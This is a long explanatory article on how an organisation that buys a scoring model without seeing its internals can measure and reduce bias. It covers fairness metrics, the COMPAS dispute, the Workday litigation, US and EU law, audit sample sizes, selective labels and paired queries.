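# Removing bias from a purchased model when the buyer cannot see its internals or training data

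## What a buyer can see, and what counts as bias

Lenders, employers, insurers and courts use statistical models to score people, for example on how likely an applicant is to repay a loan or a defendant is to commit another crime. Many of these organisations buy the model instead of building it, and are then responsible for decisions based on a formula they have never seen. Debiasing a purchased model means reducing the influence of a trait such as race, sex or age on its scores, or on the decisions the buyer makes from them. How much bias the buyer can remove depends on what the vendor lets it see. It also depends on which kind of bias the buyer means, because no single correction removes every kind.

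COMPAS, which scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is a well-documented purchase of this kind. Its vendor, Northpointe (now doing business as equivant), sells it to courts and corrections departments in the United States and treats the formula as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections chose it for the whole state in 2012. The secrecy became a problem when Eric Loomis, whose judge had cited his high COMPAS score at sentencing, objected that the score took his sex into account. In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the two sides disagreed about how the formula used sex. Loomis contended that COMPAS counts it as a risk factor. The state answered that men and women get the same assessment, and that the department then compares each person with a reference group of the same sex. The court let judges keep consulting the score,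 within limits, but required a written warning in every presentence report that includes it. The warning must mention that the vendor does not disclose how it weighs the factors, and that nobody had yet validated the score on a Wisconsin population.

Race presents a different difficulty, because COMPAS has no race input for a buyer to delete. *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica, reports that Northpointe derives its scores from 137 questions and that race is not one of them. (The company later said, in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, that the risk score itself uses six inputs; most of the other questions assess a person's needs.) Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build such a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy.

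Statisticians write S for the sensitive attribute, which is the trait that should not drive the decision. They write X for the other inputs and Y for the outcome that the model predicts. A person's group label is their recorded value of S. A proxy is a permitted input, such as a postcode, from which one can partly infer S.

Matloff and Mittal (2024), in *TowerDebias*, explain that a client usually can't drop S and retrain the model, because it has no access to the source code and may not have the training data. Even if the client could retrain, proxies can carry the influence of S into the new model. Leaving the field blank at the time of scoring is no substitute for retraining, since the vendor fitted the rest of the formula on the assumption that S would be there.

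### What the vendor lets the buyer see

At minimum, a vendor supplies only decisions to accept or refuse. From these, a buyer that knows who belongs to which group can count how often each group is accepted, but it can learn little else. It cannot tell how close a refused case came to being accepted. If the vendor supplies scores (the model's numerical output before it is turned into a decision), the buyer can choose its own cutoff or map the scores to new ones without changing the model. This is called post-processing.

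With black-box access, the buyer can also choose the inputs, but sees nothing of the model except its outputs. The buyer can submit the same loan application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and see whether the score changes. This test works only for a trait that the model takes as an input, so in the Wisconsin case it could have measured the effect of sex but not of race.

A buyer with the training data can see the past cases the vendor used to build the model, with their outcomes and sometimes their group labels. Weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and a buyer that has them can change the model itself.

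Matloff and Mittal reduce this to three cases. In the first, the client has neither the internals nor the training data, and has to gather its own data as it starts to use the tool. In the second, it has the training data but not the internals. In the third, it has both and wants a quick way to remove S from the predictions. The scheme suits statistical scoring models well enough, but it omits the case where the client has the weights without the training data, as often happens when someone downloads an open-weight language model.

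Auditors don't always mean the same thing by "white-box" access. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, follow a typology in which it means full access to the model, including its weights and the ability to train it further. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, note that people sometimes use the term for access to logits, the unbounded numbers that a classifier computes just before it converts them into probabilities. A buyer whose contract promises white-box access should check which kind of access the contract covers.

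Pitsiorlas and colleagues also measured how far richer outputs reduce the number of cases an auditor needs. They trained neural networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then simulated an auditor who draws cases one at a time. The auditor stops once the evidence is enough to decide whether the gap in positive predictions between men and women exceeds five percentage points, or after 4,000 cases at most. On Californian census data, where one model's gap was about nine points, the auditor needed an average of 2,349 cases with decisions alone, 2,157 with scores and 708 with logits. On an older census dataset with a gap of 17 points, the figures were 191, 94 and 77.

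Scores and logits helped less reliably when the audits covered only people who earned more than $50,000 and compared how often the model recognised the men and the women. On the Californian data, scores cut the average for the same model from 2,711 cases to 1,060, but with logits the auditor often reached no verdict. In the older dataset, the gaps were around eight points, not far above the tolerance. Audits there often ended without a verdict at every level of access, and neither scores nor logits consistently reduced the number of cases needed. Even where scores or logits helped, the audits compared group averages, which are only a proxy for the gap in decisions. Scores can therefore greatly reduce the number of cases a buyer needs, but a buyer that has to defend its decisions still needs to count decisions.

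### Three measures on one table

Suppose a lender has bought a model that estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and can check its estimates against the known outcomes of 1,500 people. "Qualified" here means the person would repay.

| Score | Group A, qualified | Group A, not qualified | Group B, qualified | Group B, not qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.8) | 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
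| Middle (0.5) | 150 | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Low (0.1) | 30 | 270 | 25 | 225 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 180 | 320 |

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of the outcome in every group. This score is calibrated because 80% of the people who score 0.8 are qualified in both group A (320 of 400) and group B (80 of 100), and the middle and low scores also match the actual frequencies in both groups. A loan officer who sees a 0.8 has no reason to interpret it differently for the two groups.

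Now the lender accepts only applicants with high scores. It accepts 400 of the 1,000 applicants in A (40%) and 100 of the 500 in B (20%). These rates violate demographic parity, which requires the same selection rate for every group.

Equalized odds is a condition on errors that holds when the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same in every group. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the lender accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trace the name to work by Hardt and colleagues in 2016. In the table, the true positive rate is 320 out of 500 in group A, or 0.64, and 80 out of 180 in group B, or 0.44. The false positive rate is 0.16 in A and 0.06 in B. A creditworthy person in group B is much less likely to get a loan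 than one in group A, even though the score is perfectly calibrated for both groups.

The cause is the base rate, the share of each group that is qualified: 50% in A and 36% in B. A calibrated score has to average out to the base rate within each group, so B's scores must be lower overall and fewer of its members clear any given bar. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the relation exactly. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of accepted people who are qualified, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then

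FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

With the cutoff at high scores, PPV is 0.8 in both groups, so the middle factor is 0.25. In A, p/(1 − p) is 1, so the false positive rate is 25% of the true positive rate. In B, p/(1 − p) is 0.5625, so the false positive rate is about 14% of the true positive rate. As long as the lender's acceptances are equally but not perfectly reliable in both groups, A and B cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

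A similar conflict arises if the buyer drops the cutoff and uses the scores themselves. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and so do unqualified people. They proved that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. In the table, qualified applicants average 0.67 in A and 0.58 in B, and unqualified ones average 0.33 and 0.24. Even nearly meeting the conditions requires base rates that are nearly equal or predictions that are nearly perfect. The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it also covers human judges and any rival product the buyer might consider.

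Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a simpler reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the share of the group that is qualified. That share is 0.14 higher in A than in B, so if both groups had the same error rates, A's selection rate would exceed B's by 0.14 × (TPR − FPR). This gap is zero only if qualified and unqualified people are accepted at the same rate, as in a lottery. The lender could force parity by also accepting 100 of B's 150 middle scorers at random, which would make both selection rates 40%. But then 72% of qualified people in B would be accepted, compared with 64% in A, and only 65% of the people accepted from B would be qualified, compared with 80% from A.

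The dispute over COMPAS was largely about this arithmetic, except that a high COMPAS score counts against the person. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, over two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had a medium or high score, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the charge of racial bias and pointed to predictive parity, which requires that a higher-risk rating mean the same chance of reoffending whatever the person's race. COMPAS nearly met that standard in ProPublica's own data, where 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. Chouldechova found that 51% of black defendants and 39% of white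 defendants in the Broward data reoffended. With base rates that far apart, no cutoff that satisfied predictive parity could also make both error rates equal across the two groups.

Auditors' poor access seems to be only part of the reason for disputes like this one, although Zaccour and colleagues largely blame it. Northpointe had the formula and reanalysed the same data, but still disagreed because the two sides were using different measures. Access to the formula would, however, have settled how COMPAS treats a defendant's sex.

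Calibration and equalized odds both treat the recorded outcome as the truth, and in Broward County the outcome was a new arrest. If police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, a score can pass either test and still be wrong about who commits crimes. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use outcome data, but it also does not account for whether anyone is qualified.

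### Three aims under one word

Debiasing a model can have any of three aims. The first is a score that does not use S, so that two people with the same X get the same score whatever their group labels. The second is a score that does not infer S from proxies. The third is equal results across groups, meaning equal selection rates or equal error rates.

A model can infer S without using it as an input. Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women repay in every occupation, so occupation doesn't help predict repayment once a lender knows a person's sex. A model that uses sex predicts a repayment probability of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. If the model is retrained without sex, it predicts 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 for everyone in an occupation that is 90% male, and 0.42 for everyone in one that is 90% female. The model now uses occupation as a proxy for sex, so a man in the mostly female occupation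 gets a score of 0.42 instead of 0.6.

In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) state the general rule that a prediction made without S equals the average of the predictions made with S, weighted by how likely each value of S is for someone with the same other inputs, X. They call the result proxy discrimination wherever that weighting changes the price. Matloff and Mittal aim for the same average as a remedy for bias, and their towerDebias method estimates it by averaging a vendor's scores over people with similar X. Both groups have the mathematics right, but they disagree about whether it is enough to stop using S or whether the buyer must also stop inferring it.

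Avoiding proxy inference does not guarantee equal results either. Lindholm and colleagues construct an insurance portfolio in which a customer's expected claims depend on only one permitted input, and the protected trait adds nothing to the prediction once the insurer knows the permitted inputs. A price equal to expected claims therefore involves no proxy inference. It still fails demographic parity and equalized odds, because the permitted input correlates with the trait among that insurer's customers. It also fails a version of predictive parity, because a second input that correlates strongly with the trait affects how widely claims vary, and the price does not reflect that effect. The portfolio is artificial, as they acknowledge, but one counterexample is enough to show that meeting one of these aims does not guarantee meeting the others.

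The methods available to a buyer divide along the same lines. Averaging S out of the scores is a way to stop using it, and the weights in the average determine whether this also stops the inference. Setting a different cutoff for each group is meant to equalise results, and Cruz and Hardt describe it as the most basic way to equalise error rates. They leave open whether error rates are the right thing to equalise; some researchers would use them only for diagnosis, and others reject the idea altogether. Group cutoffs also require the buyer to look up and act on each applicant's group label, which a buyer who wanted S out of the decision was trying to avoid.

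## What the law asks of the buyer and what it forbids

In both the United States and the European Union, a buyer remains liable for discrimination even when a vendor supplied the model. The buyer can often record people's group labels, though American lenders and anyone handling data on ethnicity in the EU face tight conditions. Most of the prohibitions concern using these labels to make decisions about individuals, and they rule out some of the simplest statistical corrections for bias.

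### Who is liable

The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and got none of them.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. Federal employment statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and rejecting candidates is a traditional function of employers. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, who is not liable if an employer uses it to sort workers by birthdate and drops everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the choice. She dismissed the claims that Workday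 discriminated on purpose and the claim that it is an employment agency, since it does not find candidates for employers.

An employer still cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party. A buyer's ignorance matters when the claim is about intent, but it is no defence to a claim based on a tool's effects. When Lin asked about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically black colleges, Workday's lawyer acknowledged that the employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination.

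Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action in May 2025, so that other applicants could join. On 6 March 2026 she held that job applicants, not only employees, may sue over a practice's effects on older people. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). In the most recent ruling on the vendor's liability, on 22 June 2026, Lin held that under California law Workday is responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

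No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of much larger classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each customer switches on and configures the features, a defence that would shift responsibility to the buyers.

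### Treatment and impact in American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, as when a lender gives women lower scores because they are women. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. An employer whose purchased test fails black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants may be liable for disparate impact even if it never intended that result.

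The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal employment discrimination statute, in 1991. A claim has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

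Under the third step, a buyer that tests corrections, finds one that narrows the gap without reducing accuracy, and doesn't use it has produced evidence for a future plaintiff. But measuring the gap does not by itself make the buyer an intentional discriminator. Lin dismissed the intent claims against Workday, relying on an appeals court decision that awareness of adverse consequences is not enough to prove intent.

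The usual first check for a disparity is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender in the earlier example accepted 40% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 0.5. If those had been job applicants, the employer would have needed to accept at least 32% of group B to meet the rule, or 160 people instead of 100. The rule is only a rough guide, because a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

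### What federal agencies have changed since 2025

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds.

The largest change is in lending. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A lawsuit in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn it, according to the National Consumer Law Center. Even if the rule survives, lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Creditors should not abandon disparate impact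 analysis, according to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq.

For employment, the central document is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026. It calls the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. It also treats selection procedures as presumptively job-related, so that only irrational or arbitrary ones could create liability. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the federal employment agencies have replied that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and the 1991 statute still allows disparate impact claims.

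The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to withdraw its part of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change projected to take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the measure had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would remove the official version of the four-fifths rule, but applicants could still sue. A state or a later administration could also act against a buyer that stopped measuring disparate impact because of the withdrawal.

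### State and city laws

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. In Connecticut, since 1 October 2026, an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its automated tool, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection.

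Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required vendors and buyers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed it until the end of June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. Mills describes the duty of reasonable care as still part of the law, but the replacement, which starts on 1 January 2027, instead relies mainly on notices to the people affected, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. Colorado's ordinary discrimination statutes still apply.

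New York City requires automated hiring tools to undergo an annual independent bias audit, which compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement had been ineffective.

### Recording and using labels in the United States

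An American employer may generally ask applicants to give their race and sex voluntarily, provided it keeps the answers from the people who make the hiring decision. The Americans with Disabilities Act, however, bars most questions about disability before a job offer. For six decades the EEOC collected workforce data by race and sex from larger employers. It proposed ending this requirement in July 2026 and voted 2–1 in December to end it (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The change does not forbid employers to keep their own records. Missing demographic data has already affected the Workday case, where the company argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages.

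Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It makes exceptions for home loans, where lenders must request some of this information for monitoring, and for self-tests of compliance. A credit card issuer therefore usually has to estimate applicants' groups to audit a purchased score for bias.

Using labels in decisions is much riskier than recording them. In the 1980s the US Employment Service converted aptitude test scores into percentiles within each racial group, so a black and a white applicant with the same percentile could have different raw scores. Congress banned this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for employers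 trying to reduce disparate impact.

Age is not on the list, and in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) the Supreme Court held that federal age discrimination law does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. A lower cutoff for older applicants is therefore easier to defend than one for women.

The ban's reach beyond separate cutoffs is less clear. Courts have not settled whether a score that software computes from a CV is an "employment related test", or whether an employer alters results "on the basis of" race if it applies one formula to everybody but chose that formula to narrow a racial gap. The nearest precedent concerns banding, which treats all scores within a range as equal. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed banding in general but said an employer could not adopt it to make lower black scores seem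 higher. By that reasoning, the buyer's purpose could matter as much as its formula.

Under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a buyer is also on safer ground if it fits its correction on past cases and finalizes it before scoring live applicants. New Haven had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing that white candidates did better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. The Court added that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, under which even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance.

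The law still leaves some room for voluntary affirmative action. The EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on 30 June 2026, but this does not reverse the Supreme Court decisions that allowed such plans, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026). But employers can no longer defend themselves by citing good-faith reliance on the guidelines, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). A buyer that wants to add group-based adjustments to a hiring score therefore has little legal protection.

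Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, setting separate lending cutoffs by race or sex is disparate treatment. A statistically sound credit score may use age, as long as it doesn't count age against applicants 62 or older. The main exception that let lenders consider group membership was the special purpose credit program, aimed at groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) says the 2026 rule leaves for-profit lenders practically unable to use this option.

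The Constitution also binds courts and other public bodies. It subjects their decisions to the strictest review when they are based on race, and to a less strict test when they are based on sex. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin court accepted that COMPAS could take sex into account to improve accuracy, but Loomis had brought a due process claim, not an equal protection claim.

### The European Union

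The EU's AI Act calls the vendor a provider and the buyer a deployer. Most systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, price life and health insurance or assess the risk of reoffending count as high-risk under the Act. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell the people concerned that it is using the system, and if it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider. Public bodies, lenders and life and health insurers must also assess how the system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it.

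The original Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. The negotiators wanted the change to take effect before August. A buyer should check the final wording in the Official Journal. The delay does not affect data protection or equality law, which already apply to the buyer.

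Sex and age are ordinary personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so a buyer can record them if it has a normal legal basis. Ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation are special-category data, which organisations may process only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed the data.

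That permission covered the vendor but not the buyer. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, and the May agreement kept the test of strict necessity. The extension is the most useful of the amendments for a buyer auditing a purchased model. But the permission covers finding and correcting bias, and does not allow the buyer to look up each applicant's ethnicity when making decisions.

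Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions made solely by automated means and, with narrow exceptions, forbids basing them on special-category data. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Under equality law, different cutoffs by ethnicity or sex are direct discrimination unless they fit a narrow exception for positive action. Since December 2012, insurers have also not been allowed to charge men and women different premiums.

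Under Article 25, a buyer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses another system for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants with a general-purpose language model. It then takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and the conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A buyer that expects to correct scores should therefore ask the vendor to include the correction in that assessment.

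### Legal risk by type of correction

| Correction | Main legal risk | What courts have not decided |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the sensitive attribute out of the scores | Low risk of disparate treatment, because changing a person's label does not change the score. Gaps between groups can remain, so disparate impact claims stay possible. | Whether applying one formula to everybody breaks the 1991 ban if the employer chose it to narrow a racial gap |
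| Different cutoffs for each group | Highest risk. The 1991 Act bans them in employment tests for race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. They are disparate treatment in US lending and usually direct discrimination in the EU. | Whether a score computed from a CV is an "employment related test" |
| A second model fitted with group labels but used without them | Medium risk. The buyer needs a lawful way to obtain the labels, and its purpose may come under scrutiny. | Whether using labels only in fitting counts as disparate treatment |
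| Editing the model's weights | In the EU, the buyer may become the provider. In the US, the risk depends on whether the edit uses labels and why the buyer made it. | How large an edit must be to count as a substantial modification |

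## Measuring the bias from outside

A buyer with black-box access has to measure bias on its own cases. It needs a reference set, which is a file of people with their scores and, where possible, their outcomes and group labels. The vendor's test results are a poor substitute because the people the vendor sampled may differ from the buyer's applicants.

### Building the reference set

The buyer can collect the data during a trial period in which the model scores every new case while staff go on deciding as before. For each case, the buyer logs the exact inputs, the score, the date, the model version and the decision, and adds the outcome later. It has to log refused applicants too, because it cannot compute a selection rate without them. Where the law allows group labels, the buyer should keep them in a separate file, linked by case number, that the staff who decide cases cannot open.

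The buyer then splits the set at random into two parts, fits any correction on one, and measures the result on the other, because a correction usually looks better on the cases it was fitted to than on new ones. If someone applied more than once, all their cases should go into the same part.

The log should also record the numerical precision at which the vendor runs the model, since the same weights can produce different scores at different precisions. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, had a language model predict employment from census records. At full precision, it selected 45% of people and failed an audit by sex because the gap in selection rates was 5.7 percentage points, above the tolerance of 5. A faster 8-bit version selected 54% and passed with a gap of 4.2 points. But it failed when the cutoff was moved so that it selected as many people as the original,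 so the earlier pass does not show that it was fairer. Across the study, verdicts changed at fixed cutoffs only where sampling error had already left them in doubt.

### How many people the audit needs

Any gap measured on a sample is uncertain. Write p for a group's selection rate and n for the number of people in it. The 95% margin of error on the gap between groups A and B is

margin = 1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

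With selection rates near 30% and 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the gap between the groups is 4 percentage points. If the measured gap is 3 points, the true gap could therefore be zero or as large as 7 points.

Planning an audit requires a slightly different calculation. Suppose the buyer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of people it needs in each group is

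n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 1,300

The 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people. A buyer that holds back half its reference set for testing needs about 2,600 people per group, so that the test half contains 1,300.

Comparing true positive rates takes several times more people, because only qualified people count towards them. If the rate is near 50%, the same calculation gives about 1,570 qualified people per group. In the earlier lending example, 36% of group B was qualified, so the lender would need about 4,400 people from that group. If only 10% were qualified, it would need almost 16,000. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) simulated audits of clinical risk models and found that 8,000 people per group gave a 73% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in error rates, and 12,000 gave 88%.

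The lender's 1,500 applicants are enough to show that large gaps exist but not to measure them precisely. The gap in selection rates is 20 percentage points, plus or minus 4.6, and the gap in true positive rates is about 20 points, plus or minus 8.4.

Failing to find a gap may only mean the sample was too small. In the synthetic patient data that Roy and colleagues used, error rates differed by 11 points on average between age groups, yet the difference was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases. The smallest age group had about 30 patients with the disease, too few to reliably detect a gap of less than 33 points. A buyer that reports "no significant difference" should also report the smallest gap it could have detected.

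The margin formula becomes unreliable for small groups, such as women over 60 from one ethnic minority. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian method instead when there are fewer than 30 accepted or refused people either inside or outside the group. The method starts by treating all selection rates as equally plausible, updates on the counts, and draws thousands of possible gaps from the result. The middle 95% of those draws replaces the usual margin. Some groups remain too small for any method. If the model refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can conclude that the model disadvantages it, even if all of them are refused.

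### Outcomes the buyer never sees

A lender only learns whether an applicant will repay if it approves the loan. This is called the selective labels problem. Employers have it too, because they never see how rejected candidates would have performed.

Suppose the lender in the example had lent only to people with high scores. Its records would show that 320 people in group A and 80 in group B repaid, but not that another 180 in A and 100 in B would have repaid if accepted. Everyone known to be qualified would be someone the lender had accepted, so the measured true positive rate would be 100% in both groups instead of 64% in A and 44% in B. Selection rates would still be correct because they can be calculated without knowing who would repay, which is why *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) sets them aside as a problem already solved.

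Without assumptions about whether the refused applicants would have repaid, the buyer can only estimate a range for the true positive rate. In group B, the rate would be 100% if none of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, and 17% if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem for accuracy measures in general.

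The most reliable remedy is to approve some applicants at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, who had such a sample from a real lender, warn in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that testing a scoring model only on accepted customers overstates its performance. Random approvals are expensive, however. If the example lender approved one in ten of the people it would otherwise refuse, about 72 of the 100 extra loans would default. Only 40 of those 100 loans would go to group B, so the estimate of B's true positive rate could still fall between roughly 0.35 and 0.6.

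A cheaper method, also from Kozodoi and colleagues, gives each refused applicant an assumed probability of default, fills in the missing outcomes at random many times, and averages the results. The average is only as accurate as those probabilities, which are hardest to estimate when staff have overruled the model for reasons missing from the file, such as a court judgment against the applicant.

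The trial period helps a little here, because staff will accept some people the model would have refused. But staff don't choose those people at random, so the buyer can't treat them as typical of everyone with a low score.

Complete records can also be wrong, as when the COMPAS data uses arrests to stand in for crimes. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) consider what would happen if police missed more white offenders than black ones. In their main example, they assume that the records for black defendants are accurate but that 12% of white defendants reoffended without being arrested. The two groups' true reoffending rates would then be equal.

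With ProPublica's figures, their formulas put the share of white reoffenders who had low scores between 37% and 60%, against a recorded 48%. The figure for black reoffenders is 28%, so a gap remains in every case. Predictive parity, which equivant cited in its defence, may not hold. Among white defendants with medium or high scores, the share who reoffended could be from 59% to 94%, compared with 63% for black defendants. If the uncaught offenders had medium or high scores as often as the caught ones, it would be 77%, and the same score would indicate a higher risk for a white defendant than for a black one.

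How reliably error rates reveal a model's bias depends on what the buyer records as the outcome. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that in lending, a missed payment is the event the lender wants to predict. An employer that tests a hiring score against supervisors' ratings gets a less reliable measurement, because any bias in the ratings will carry over into the error rates.

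### Paired queries

In a paired query, the buyer sends the model the same case twice, changing only the sensitive attribute. This test needs no outcomes or group labels, and a difference in score shows that the model uses the attribute directly.

The buyer should first send some cases twice, unchanged, to see whether the scores stay the same. In one of the configurations that Zhang and Chu tested, the decision on a case could depend on which other cases the machine processed with it. After that, a few hundred varied cases are more informative than a handful, because a model may use sex only in combination with something else, such as part-time work. The buyer can report the average change in score, the largest change, and how many decisions change at its cutoff. For language models, auditors often change the name on a CV instead, which raises questions covered later.

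Paired queries miss bias that works through proxies. A paired query on sex would find nothing in the earlier example of a model that used occupation as a proxy for sex. The models that Roy and colleagues audited never received any of the 15 sensitive attributes, so they would all have passed a paired test. Yet error rates differed by about 51 points on average between patients with different types of health insurance. The data were synthetic and built to contain such proxies, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real hospitals.

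A buyer could instead change the suspected proxies, for example by giving an applicant a postcode from another area. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic partly on this idea. It classified all 144 test cases correctly when given the right list of proxies. With a wrong list, it missed all 48 cases in which the model relied too heavily on a proxy, and it gave no warning. A buyer has to compare results between groups to find the effect of proxies it hasn't thought of, and that comparison requires labels.

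### When group labels are missing

The best source of a demographic label is the person it describes, but many people don't provide one. LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its US members (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*). The members who answer also differ from those who don't. When LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, it got the direction of the bias right but could not determine its size.

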